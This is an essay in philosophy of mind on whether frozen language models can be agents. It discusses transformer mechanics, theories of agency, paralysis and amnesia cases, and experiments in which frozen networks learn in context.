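# Can a Frozen Language Model Be an Agent? Prompts, Fixed Weights and the Goals of Predictors

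## What a frozen language model is, and what it would take to be an agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Developers train the network on a very large body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it computes. Once they stop, the weights are frozen, and every user gets answers computed with the same weights.

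Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a frozen language model can be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* defines an agent very broadly as a being with the capacity to act. Doubts arise because a model computes only when someone gives it input, its weights no longer change, and its basic training consisted of predicting text. How much these facts matter depends partly on how the model works and partly on what "agent" means.

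### How a transformer produces text

A program first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and further arithmetic transforms the result. After the last layer, the network scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. These calculations use the network's weights without changing them.

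A single pass through the network yields a probability distribution, which a small program outside the network turns into text. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that, given "A cat is …", assigns 90% to "an animal" and 10% to "cute". The program can draw at random with those odds, so that about one run in ten continues with "cute", or it can take the most probable token every time. It then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the lengthened text, so an answer of four hundred tokens takes four hundred passes. This continues until the program picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

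Only the text carries over from one pass to the next, along with some stored intermediate results that the network could recompute from the text. Everything the network can currently read is usually called the context. It contains the prompt, which is the text someone supplied, and whatever the model has produced so far.

### What the training measures

The first and longest phase of training, pretraining, has one target: the model should give high probability to the token that actually comes next. Developers measure failure at this with a quantity called the loss,

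$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it on the basis of all the tokens before it. Take the text "The cat slept" and treat it as three tokens. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.20 as an opening, "cat" 0.05 after "The", and "slept" 0.10 after "The cat". With natural logarithms the three terms are 1.61, 3.00 and 2.30, and the loss is about 6.91. If an adjustment of the weights raises the probability of "slept" to 0.50, the last term falls to 0.69 and the loss to about 5.30. Training consists of a vast number of such adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss on some batch of text.

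It matters a great deal for the question of agency that, during pretraining, the network's outputs never affect what it reads next. Suppose that after "The" the model had put 40% on "dog". The training procedure would not sample "dog" and continue from it. The next probability that counts is that of "slept" after "The cat", because "The cat" is what the text contains. But when people use the finished model, every token it produces becomes part of its input.

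A network that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text, so if the text is a question, a plausible continuation may be an answer or more questions, as on an exam paper. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a tool-using system. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own text, people or programs score the result, and the weights shift towards outputs with high scores. Ward (2025) writes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that this arguably makes a model better at coherent goal-directed behaviour. The assistants that the public uses have all had post-training, so the claim that a model "was only trained to predict the next token" is true only of base models. After post-training the weights normally freeze again.

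### The weights, the run and the system

People use "the model" to mean the weights, one run of the network, or a whole deployed system. The weights are a file that does nothing until a machine runs it, and thousands of machines can hold identical copies. In a run, a machine applies the weights to one context and keeps extending that context, as in a single conversation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) defines a deployed system as $S = (M, H, E, U)$: the model, the harness (the software that assembles prompts, keeps memory, offers tools and retries failed steps), the environment the system operates in, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing the commands that the harness makes available can alter what the system achieves without changing the weights.

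If there is an agent, it is unclear which of these it would be, because each candidate has problems. The weights and the network's design together define an abstract function, but *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports an objection from the philosopher David Chalmers that such a function need not be running anywhere. A particular piece of hardware fits no better, because one conversation may move between machines and would then involve several individuals. *Where is the Mind?* favours the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines an agent that over time receives updated weights, a modified system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and new conversations. It then becomes unclear when the original agent has ceased to exist.

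People can debate agency without solving these puzzles, as long as they distinguish between the candidates. The claim that a model "does nothing by itself" is always true of the weights but false of a run in progress. The claim that it "cannot learn" is true of frozen weights, but much less obviously true of a system that saves notes to a file and loads them later.

### Three accounts of agency

The most permissive account comes from computer science. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For software, perceptions can be keystrokes and file contents, and an action can be displaying something on a screen. They describe an agent's behaviour by a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action, or to the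 probabilities of different actions if the agent randomises. A language model's distribution over next tokens, given its context, has this form, so a chatbot is an agent in this sense. But so is a pocket calculator that displays "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", so we learn very little about a chatbot by classifying it this way. Russell and Norvig accept that the calculator qualifies, and remark that such an analysis would hardly help anyone to understand calculators. They mean the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

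Being predictable as a holder of beliefs and goals is a more demanding test. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, a strategy in which we treat an object as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act to further those wants. The strategy works on people, most animals and a chess computer, which will not take your knight because it "knows" that the exchange would lose it a rook. It also seems to work on a lectern, if we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance gives no prediction that we did not already have. He answers the objection that this makes agency depend on the observer by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They would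 foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares, but would miss something real if they failed to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Adopting the stance is optional, but how well it works is an objective fact. Whether a language model is an agent then becomes an empirical question of whether attributed beliefs and goals predict its output better than the bare description "it produces likely continuations". Ward, who builds on Dennett, looks for behaviour that adapts robustly across a range of environments in the service of coherent goals. He notes that language models may instead adapt to spurious features of the prompt, and in those cases predictions from the stance would go wrong.

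Many philosophers of action hold that an agent must really have beliefs and desires, and that these must cause its actions. According to the standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, something is an intentional action if the agent's own mental states cause it in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's point of view. I turn on the light intentionally because I want to see and believe that the switch will help. If this also alerts a burglar, I have done that too, but not intentionally. Most defenders of this theory are realists, who think a system must have internal states with the right content, even if attributing beliefs and desires to it successfully predicts its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews the main theories of belief and desire and concludes that language agents can have both on a wide range of them. It concedes that someone who defines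 these states by their role in an empirical theory of human cognition may reject this conclusion. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have agency, at least of the kind that moral responsibility requires. He argues that learned probabilistic mappings from input to output fully characterise what a language model does, and that a random draw from them is not a choice. The claim about mappings cannot establish his conclusion alone, because Russell and Norvig describe the behaviour of every agent, including humans, as a mapping from input to action. His argument has to depend on his other claim, that whatever meaning the model's states have is borrowed from people. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that claim.

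On a workable definition, an agent is a system that selects actions because of what it represents as their outcomes. This keeps the causal core of the third account and leaves the rest open. The calculator and the lectern fail this test, and a system can pass it without being conscious. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil use a stricter definition, which requires an agent to form new goals out of its individual history, like a capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone and then starts cracking every object it finds. They conclude that language models are not agents yet. Some other accounts require an agent to have a body that maintains itself.

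Whether a system is intelligent is a separate question from whether it is an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people do not usually count AlphaFold as an agent, because it only predicts the structures of proteins. They see little reason to deny some degree of agency to the larva of a sponge, which cannot plan but swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Experts also differ on current AI. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites Luciano Floridi, who sees agency without human-like intelligence, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who expect later generations to recognise today's leading language models as the first artificial general intelligence. Chai and Railton do link intelligence to agency in one respect, since they think animals became intelligent by acting and learning from the results.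 This claim about the origin of intelligence leaves open whether a network could become intelligent by learning from text.

### The three arguments

The inactivity argument:

1. A frozen model computes nothing until someone gives it a prompt.
2. An agent must be able to start acting without such a trigger.
3. So a frozen model is not an agent.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil note that even elaborate systems built on language models need an initial prompt to start. The second premise is harder to assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that agents initiate their actions, but none on what initiating is. If it means that the agent's own beliefs and intentions cause the action, then a person who answers a question has initiated the answer, and needing a prompt does not in principle prevent a system from being an agent. If it means a power to begin something spontaneously,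 for no prior reason, the premise looks stronger.

The fixed-weights argument:

1. After training, a model's weights do not change, so it cannot learn from what happens to it.
2. Intelligence requires such learning (or, in another version, agency does).
3. So a frozen model is not intelligent (or not an agent).

Russell and Norvig's example of the sphex wasp offers some support. The wasp drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and will repeat this dozens of times without learning that the plan is failing. Russell and Norvig say such creatures lack autonomy, but they still call them agents.

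The objective argument:

1. Training rewarded the model only for predicting the next token.
2. Training of that kind cannot produce goals.
3. An agent must have goals.
4. So the model is not an agent.

As stated, this argument applies only to base models. The disputed step is its second premise, which infers what the trained network contains from what the training rewarded. Ward points out that even a system trained by reinforcement may fail to adopt its reward as its goal. Conversely, training for prediction might produce a network that searches for outputs according to some objective of its own (researchers call this a mesa-optimiser).

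Each of these arguments could be right while the other two are wrong, because each identifies a different deficiency and relies on a different claim about what agency requires. A chess program that computes only after its opponent moves, but that was trained by playing to win and adjusts its weights after every game, is open only to the inactivity argument. Only the fixed-weights argument applies to a warehouse robot that acts all day on a camera feed, with frozen weights that came from training on successful deliveries. A weather-forecasting program that takes in readings continuously, and updates its weights after each one to predict the next reading better, avoids both of those objections but is still not an agent if the objective argument is sound.

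## The model that waits for a prompt and the patient who cannot move

Needing a prompt disqualifies a language model as an agent only if agents must be able to start by themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give a reason for this requirement in *Transforming Agency*. They write from the embodied and enactive approaches to the mind, which hold that thinking grows out of the way a living body deals with its surroundings. They admit that it is difficult to deny agency to systems like ChatGPT on the rival view, where a mind is whatever draws inferences from representations of the world. A reader who holds that view can therefore reject their conclusion without disputing anything they report about language models.

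### Doing something by oneself

Barandiaran and Almendros use a definition of agency that Barandiaran and other colleagues proposed in 2009, after comparing definitions from robotics, software engineering, psychology and philosophy. Those definitions shared the idea of "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". From this they derive three conditions, which they call individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

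Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It has individuality because it continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that divides it from the water. It has normativity because it would fall apart if this process stopped, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. The bacterium also changes its own movement to get more sugar. The water affects it too, but the bacterium is the source of this behaviour, and they call this imbalance "interactional asymmetry". They find a similar organisation in people, above the level of metabolism. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right, and by struggling she keeps up the habits and interests that make her a philosopher.

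They argue that a language model fails the condition of individuality outright, because people build, power and maintain it, and nothing it outputs helps to produce or preserve it. They also find it hard to say which thing would be the individual, a difficulty discussed in the previous section. The model's failure to meet the condition has little to do with prompts. A model that ran day and night would also fail, and so would a robot that made elaborate plans but relied on technicians for power and repairs.

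Barandiaran and Almendros also conclude that ChatGPT lacks normativity, because it is in no danger of falling apart if it answers badly, and the loss function that shaped it belongs to its developers. As evidence, they say that such a model can often find the errors in its answer when asked but never does so unprompted. That claim is too strong for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) prints a passage in which such a model stops partway through a mathematical problem and rechecks its steps without a new prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss reasoning models too, and this example would probably not change their verdict. They call the text of these models "purpose-structured", meaning that it has the form of purposeful work because the model learned from people's purposeful writing. In their view, nothing makes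 a correct answer matter to the model, so correcting an error only produces more text of the same form.

Barandiaran and Almendros discuss prompts under interactional asymmetry, the condition that an agent be the source of its own behaviour. They compare a language model to something that rolls downhill after a push, where the prompt is the push and the path is fixed except for chance. To show how this differs from action, they describe a hospital patient in a nurse's care. The nurse's actions serve the patient's goals, but the patient has not acted, because the nurse is the source of the behaviour. Yet this is the one condition they say a language model fails only in part. The model reads its own output, so it reshapes the slope as it goes down, and software that gives it memory, tools and plans shifts more of the control to it.

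So Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models least harshly on the condition that most resembles the inactivity argument. They base their firm conclusion that language models are not autonomous agents on the other two conditions. Someone whose only argument is that "it only responds to prompts" is relying on the weakest part of their case.

Van Lier, whose later work with Muñoz-Gil came up above, interprets the dependence on prompts differently. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* starts from the observation that ChatGPT writes nothing without a prompt and nothing worthwhile without a suitable one, so the user and the model produce the text together. On this view, if there is an agent, it is the pair, with the user in charge. This is a fair description of someone drafting a letter with a chatbot and correcting it line by line. It fits less well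 when a user types one sentence and leaves the system to work alone, and van Lier already remarks on how simple the prompts are compared with what comes out. Joint work also doesn't settle whether the model is an agent, since a ghostwriter who produces a memoir with a client in charge is an agent too.

### Thinking without moving

A common reply to the inactivity argument is that a person can be thinking while doing nothing that anyone can see. Anaesthetists had a practical reason to find out whether this was true when surgical teams began using curare in the 1930s and 1940s. Curare, a plant poison, stops nerves from activating muscles, and some clinicians believed that it also put patients to sleep. A few operated on paralysed patients with only local anaesthetic or none.

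In January 1946 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had his colleagues paralyse him while he was awake. They published the result in 1947 as *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine*. *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, the notes to an episode of the Curious Clinicians medical podcast, gives a minute-by-minute account. The infusion of purified curare began at 2:11 pm. By 2:20 Smith could not speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers, and his colleagues kept asking whether he was awake. At 2:26 he was still answering correctly and could feel pain, although he could no longer open his eyelids or breathe unaided. Over the next twenty minutes he lost all remaining voluntary movement. His colleagues put a tube into his windpipe at 2:45 and gave him the first dose of an antidote at 2:51. Thirty years later he could still describe the panic of feeling that he was drowning and desperately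 wanting one deep breath.

This was one man who knew what was going to happen to him, and the main evidence for the period of full paralysis is his memory. But later experiments agree with his account. In *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*, Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993) completely paralysed three fully conscious people to study how breathless they felt as carbon dioxide built up. *The Experience of Complete Neuromuscular Blockade in Awake Humans* (Topulos, Lansing and Banzett, 1993) found no impairment of memory, thought or decision-making. Its subjects could still signal answers (in experiments of this kind, a tight cuff can keep the drug out of one arm so the hand still works). They used a branching questionnaire to tell the experimenter what they needed, and corrected him when he misunderstood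 an answer.

Patients with severe brain injuries may give no such signal, so researchers have looked for one in the brain itself. Owen and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, studied a 23-year-old woman five months after a traffic accident. She was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness at the bedside. While she lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain, they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house, for thirty seconds at a time. The tennis instruction raised activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, and the house instruction raised activity in regions that people use to find their way around. The researchers could not tell her brain responses from those of healthy volunteers.

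Nachev and Husain, and separately Greenberg, objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered these patterns automatically. Owen's group replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that, given further data and earlier imaging studies, the patterns could not have arisen that way without awareness. The worry about language models is much the same, that a cue triggers a well-practised response. The two sides disagreed about whether the woman's response depended on understanding the instruction. Neither thought she had to imagine tennis without being asked, and a prompted response can be evidence of understanding.

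The same reasoning gives much weaker support to the claim that a language model thinks. Owen's group knew what brain activity accompanies deliberate imagining because healthy people could report what they were doing. The patient had the same kind of brain as they did. Nobody has a comparison group of language models already known to think. The scanner study helps to show that responding to prompts is compatible with thinking, but it gives no evidence that any particular model thinks.

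Later studies make it unlikely that the woman's result was a fluke. Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, gave the tennis and house tasks to 54 patients, and 5 of them produced the right brain activity on instruction. Doctors could find no voluntary behaviour at the bedside in two of the five. One patient then used the tasks to communicate, imagining tennis for "yes" and the house for "no". He correctly answered five of six factual questions about his life, and on the sixth there was almost no activity to interpret. Answering this way requires more than associating a word with an image, because the patient has to work out the answer and then choose the image that stands for it.

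In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien and colleagues (2024) tested 353 patients at six centres with brain scans, EEG (which records electrical activity from the scalp), or both. Of the 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) followed commands mentally, according to the scans or EEG. The true share may be higher, because the tests miss many people who can understand commands. Only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands passed the same tests.

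### Thoughts that nobody asked for

All three scanner studies prompted their patients. A sceptic about language models could accept every result and still say that the patients' brain activity, like a model's activity, followed instructions. Evidence that a motionless person thinks without instructions has to come from what people have said afterwards, or managed to say at the time.

Smith's colleagues asked him whether he was awake, and he wished for a breath of air without being asked to. One could object that the air hunger was itself a stimulus, which came from his body instead of a questioner. A better case may be *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024), a report on anaesthetists who underwent the paralysis themselves. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a newsletter article on this research, paralysis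 with one of the drugs felt no different from lying comfortably at rest. Anxiety was still common, and one volunteer was convinced that they were about to die. The volunteers were professionals who knew the drug would wear off, so nobody had suggested this to them.

Jean-Dominique Bauby's memoir *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) gives a still clearer example. A stroke in 1995 left Bauby, a French journalist, with locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed. He dictated the book by blinking his left eye while an assistant recited the alphabet. He describes composing the passages in his head before the assistant arrived, revising them word by word and learning them by heart. Because he chose each letter in response to the assistant's recital, a record of the dictation alone would make him look like a system that responds to prompts, and it would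 omit the planning he did when nobody was prompting him.

### What goes on between calls

The paralysis cases show that thinking does not require movement, so it is a mistake to infer from a silent screen alone that nothing can be happening. But the analogy between Bauby and a language model fails when we consider his mornings, because he was thinking while he lay still, whereas nothing happens in an idle model.

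A resting brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, though it makes up only about 2% of the body's weight. *The Brain's Dark Energy* (Raichle, 2006) estimates that 60% to 80% of the brain's energy supports communication between its cells, and that responding to the demands of the moment may increase the total by as little as 0.5% to 1%. On these figures, asking someone a question changes the brain's energy use only slightly. A language model, by contrast, does computation on a conversation only in response to a prompt. When the answer is complete, the text stays in storage unprocessed. If the user comes back a year later and the weights and software are the same, the probabilities for the next token will be the same as they would have been after a second.

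The closest equivalent of Smith under curare is a model that is running while nobody can see its output. This is common, since many reasoning models produce long working that the user never reads. If that working amounts to thought, it is still thought when hidden, and the experiments on paralysed people are relevant.

An idle model is more like a patient undergoing a certain kind of aortic surgery than like Bauby. In some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to about 18°C and stop the circulation. The electrical activity of her cortex ceases for half an hour or so, and she isn't thinking during that time. If all goes well, she wakes with the memories and plans she had before. We would not say that she was acting during the operation, but we also would not say that she had stopped being the sort of thing that can act, or that her agency was in doubt because other people had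 to restart her. Being idle between calls therefore does not show that a model lacks agency while it is running. But the comparison also means that a defender of model agency cannot use Bauby to suggest that a model might be thinking between messages.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, uses a motionless thinker to dispute the suggestion that a system like GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) contains the intelligence and that agency is an optional addition. Someone lying still in bed, he notes, can have rewarding or unpleasant thoughts, and can hit on an idea that overturns something she believed. Byrnes compares this to playing a video game. At each point the thinker has many possible moves, such as looking for an analogy or checking whether a pattern holds more widely, and each move affects which others become available. Often she finds out only much later which moves were good.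 To make progress on a hard subject, she has to try different lines of thought and learn which kinds work. She decides what to attend to, which question to ask next and which book to go back to.

If Byrnes is right, paralysis doesn't leave a person with intelligence and no agency. It removes bodily action, while she goes on selecting her next thought because of where she expects it to lead. (Byrnes himself leaves open whether to call this agency, since it depends on the definition. On the working definition above it would count, provided that directing one's attention is an action.)

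During a long run, a reasoning model may try one approach to a problem, abandon it and take up another, and reinforcement learning will have strengthened the kinds of step that tended to lead to correct answers. That resembles the choice of moves in Byrnes's comparison, although the reward changed the model only during training. We can't tell from exploratory-looking text whether the model takes a step because it represents where the step leads. We would have to examine its internal workings. A plainer difference is that the woman in bed can drop the problem and think about her sister, while a model usually stays with a user's problem and does not start on another when it finishes.

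### A thermostat, an emulation and a clock

Perhaps the inactivity argument requires an agent to be always running. But running all the time is not enough to make something an agent. A thermostat monitors the temperature through the night and turns on the heating at four in the morning without a prompt. Yet it doesn't represent a warm house as something its switching will bring about, and it would switch in exactly the same way if the boiler had been disconnected for a month.

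Nor does it seem necessary. Imagine a brain emulation, a computer simulation of one person's brain detailed enough to respond as that brain would. Suppose it advances by one millisecond of simulated time whenever somebody presses a button. Between presses it computes nothing, like a language model between calls. At one press a second, a thought that would take the person three seconds takes fifty minutes, but the emulation goes through the same sequence of states as it would without pauses. If the emulated person decides to leave a lecture, the person pressing the button has had no part in the decision. It would be strange to say that the emulation becomes an agent only when it is set to advance automatically.

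Barandiaran and Almendros could deny that the emulation is an agent at all, because it has no metabolism and depends on others to maintain it. But this objection doesn't depend on the pauses, since it would apply at any speed, even if the emulation ran continuously.

A clock can do for a language model what the motor does for the emulation. Suppose a short program calls a model every hour and instructs it to read a company's server logs and report anything unusual. At three in the morning the model finds a fault and sends a message, without anyone having triggered the call. If the model had failed to be an agent only because it needed a human trigger, a few lines of scheduling code would have made it one. If we instead count the whole system, clock included, as the agent, almost any program could meet the condition with the help of a timer, so the condition would exclude almost nothing.

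Many people still feel that nothing important has changed when a clock sends the messages. I think this is because the scheduled message gives the model a task as well as an occasion to compute, whereas the person at the emulation's button supplies only the next millisecond. Van Lier discusses a comparable case, the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robot carry them out. It works without human intervention, but within a routine that people set in advance, and van Lier leaves open whether this is autonomy or automation at a higher level.

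A language model, too, can be started without being told what to write about. Someone can run a base model on nothing but the marker that opens a document. It may then produce a recipe or the middle of a court judgment, and if it is run again it will probably produce something unrelated. The output gives no sign that the model had a project it was waiting to continue. An emulated person restarted in an empty room, by contrast, would go back to whatever was on her mind.

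### Whose goals keep it going

The remaining part of the inactivity argument is about where the goals come from. In an ordinary exchange, a user wants something, their request starts the run, and the work stops when the request has been met or the user gives up. Barandiaran and Almendros capture this by distinguishing an automaton, which can carry out long operations without supervision, from an autonomous system, which sets its own norms.

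Someone else's request can start an agent's work. A translator who takes on a contract did not choose the book, but she chooses each phrase for the effect she expects it to have on a reader. By the working definition, she would be an agent even if she had only ever worked on other people's books. She also took the contract for reasons of her own, perhaps to pay the rent, and those reasons will remain when the translation is done. If a model selects its phrases the way she does, it too is an agent while it translates. It may have no lasting reasons of its own, which would make it less autonomous than she is, but I think it would be a mistake to conclude that it isn't selecting anything.

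The premise also exaggerates how much comes from the user. When an assistant refuses a request for help with a nerve agent, the user's message started the run, but the refusal comes from dispositions that the developers trained into the weights and that are present in every conversation. One could find out how much of a system's behaviour comes from such dispositions by changing the task, the wording and the user and seeing which aims stay the same. If all the aims change with the prompt, they are the user's, and the model is carrying them out. Aims are harder to attribute to the user if they persist and the system finds new means to achieve them when a prompt blocks the old ones. When a system runs for a long time on notes it wrote itself, the original prompt may explain less and less of its behaviour, though this varies between systems.

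The fact that persistent aims of this kind come from the developers is no objection, because people's aims come from their genes and upbringing, and nobody chooses a first goal without already wanting something. Barandiaran and Almendros have a better objection, that an aim is a system's own only if pursuing it helps keep the system in existence. This test is easy to apply to the bacterium but harder to apply to a hunger striker, whose aim may kill him. They can answer that he is sustaining the network of habits and commitments that makes him who he is, since they allow that kind of identity to ground norms for human beings. But if an identity can be a pattern of behaviour rather than a metabolism, it is less obvious that only a living thing could have one. They argue that people acquire such an identity because each action changes the brain and leaves the person slightly more disposed to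 act in the same way, whereas nothing a frozen model writes changes its weights.

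## Fixed weights, amnesia and learning from the prompt

### A dead man's will

One version of the fixed-weights argument compares a trained GPT model to a man who has died and left a will. It comes from a comment on "Simulators", a 2022 essay that treats a language model as a simulator of many different characters. The will might leave money to the man's son only if the son marries, so what happens to the money depends on the son, but the father made all the decisions while he was alive. The commenter thought that GPT, likewise, could only carry out plans it had formed during training. It could not make a new plan if something unexpected happened, and it would not remember having succeeded. He defined intelligence as the ability to learn and apply new knowledge and skills, and by that definition GPT stopped being intelligent when its training ended.

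Other readers replied that the commenter was confusing frozen weights with amnesia. A model reads its own output, so when it writes out a calculation, it can use a result from two lines earlier. The commenter doubted that GPT could tell its own words from the user's. One reader thought it could in principle, by identifying words to which it would have assigned a low probability. For many purposes the distinction doesn't matter, since a person can finish a sum on a blackboard without knowing who began it.

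The commenter also called GPT a search engine for material it had created before the end of training. A reader objected that a table of ready-made responses would need an entry for everything the user might do, since a user can take a conversation in any direction. Even if a short message had twenty tokens and only ten were plausible at each position, there would be $10^{20}$ possible messages, or over 500 million for each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights. The weights have no room for that many responses, so they must contain ways of working them out. The comparison with a will still partly holds, since a will also consists of rules and doesn't list every possible event, but the commenter now has to show that a fixed rule cannot learn.

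He pointed out that GPT, without the random choice of tokens, would always give the same response to the same prompt, like a calculator. One reader replied that if physics is deterministic, a person returned to exactly the same state would also do the same thing again, and that this would not make people unintelligent. But the reader admitted a difference. The laws of physics look blind and mechanical, and the structure that makes a person intelligent is in the current state of the world. In GPT, much more of the structure is in the fixed part, and some of it amounts to stored memories. It therefore matters whether the context, which does change, can come to hold a new skill. Another reader proposed testing whether GPT-3 could learn a variation on pig Latin. If nobody had written about the variation before, it would count as new knowledge even by the commenter's definition.

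About seven months later, after GPT-4's release, the commenter changed his mind about GPT-3 and called it "a crippled intelligence". He wrote that GPT-4 had a much longer short-term memory but still could not adjust its weights, which he regarded as long-term memory.

### The patient H.M.

The patient Henry Molaison, known in the scientific literature as H.M., had almost exactly this combination. In 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. He could keep information in mind for a few minutes, according to *Memory, modelling and Marr*, or for about thirty seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. He did not recognise the hospital staff. Yet *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde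 Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports no impairment of his personality or general knowledge, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at 44 and 112 in his early seventies.

The psychologist Brenda Milner had H.M. trace the outline of a star while he looked in a mirror and could not see his arm directly. He improved over three days, although the task seemed entirely new to him each day. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that he received spoken instructions every time and used them, which many accounts leave out. Those instructions were enough to give him a goal, even though he would soon forget them.

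H.M. was clearly acting when he traced the star, and he was clearly intelligent. So neither agency nor intelligence requires the ability to form lasting conscious memories. The objection that GPT would not remember its successes therefore fails, since H.M. did not remember his either.

But H.M.'s brain could still change. Besides learning to trace the star, he learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room every day, even though he did badly on tests of spatial memory. This learning must have left physical traces in his brain that outlasted his short-term memory. A frozen model keeps nothing comparable from one conversation to the next, so its condition is more severe than his in this respect. But it is milder in how much the model can hold at once, because a current model's context can fit a long book, while H.M. could hold a few minutes at most.

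Every patient's brain keeps changing, so a closer comparison has to be imaginary. Suppose a drug could block every lasting change in the connections between H.M.'s brain cells for ten minutes, without disturbing whatever keeps an instruction in mind. (A brain may need rapid changes in its connections even to hold a thought, in which case no such drug is possible.) He would trace the star as well as he had the day before, but he would not improve. We would have little reason to say that he had stopped acting for those ten minutes. An agent seems to need the results of earlier learning, which a trained model has, but does not seem to need to be learning at every moment. A defender of the fixed-weights argument can reply that the drug only suspends H.M.'s capacity to learn, whereas a frozen model has no such capacity. Researchers have tested whether frozen networks can learn.

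### A frozen network that learns by trial and error

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer only to make predictions, froze it, and found that it improved by trial and error at tasks that were new to it. One task is a game called Dark Room, unrelated to the philosophical problem of that name. The player starts in the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and has twenty moves. It receives its own coordinates but not the goal's. Each move that puts or keeps it on the goal square earns one point. After twenty moves the player returns to the centre for another round, with the goal in the same place. The goal square differs between versions of the game, so a player can only find it by exploring.

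The researchers first had an ordinary reinforcement-learning program, which adjusts its weights as it plays, learn many versions of such games from scratch. They saved 2,000 records of this learning, running from aimless early moves to competent play. Then they trained the transformer to predict which move came next in the records, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

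where $\theta$ stands for the transformer's weights, $a_t^{(n)}$ is the move at step $t$ of record $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is what the player observed just before it, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history of earlier observations, moves and points. This is the loss of a language model with moves in place of words. The transformer could read in the records when a player had scored, but it never played during training, and nothing rewarded it for points.

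A player that finds the goal in one round tends to return to it in later rounds. To predict this, the transformer has to work out from the history where the points came from. Because the recorded players keep improving, the best prediction is often a move slightly better than the ones so far.

For the test, the researchers froze the weights and gave the transformer games from a separate set, starting with an empty context. It chose moves using its own predictions, and each move and its result were added to the context. Its scores rose from round to round. On the grid games they eventually matched those of RL², an established method that had trained by playing the games itself for a billion steps. One of these games has a hidden key and door, with 6,561 possible combinations of positions, and the transformer did almost as well as possible on combinations that were mostly absent from its training.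 In a three-dimensional maze, which it saw only as images, its score came within 13% of RL²'s.

To test whether the transformer had just learned to copy good play, the researchers trained an identical one only on records of experts, who already knew where to go. In most of the games it failed to improve, because it had to explore at the start of a new game and the experts in its data never did. The researchers also tested whether the original transformer was merely relying on where rewards had usually been in training. In a game with ten levers, the rewards were mostly under odd-numbered levers in training and mostly under even-numbered ones in the test. The transformer still found them, nearly as well as the standard method whose records it had learned from.

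The transformer needed varied training to acquire this ability. When trained on 18 or fewer versions of the key-and-door game, it did not learn anything during the test. It learned a little with 37 to 151 versions and did best with 1,212 or more. To play almost perfectly, it also needed a context long enough to cover two to four rounds, since otherwise it could not compare them.

The researchers trained a transformer on only every tenth round of the records, so the players appeared to improve faster than they had. With its weights frozen, the transformer then learned new games in fewer rounds than the program that had produced the records.

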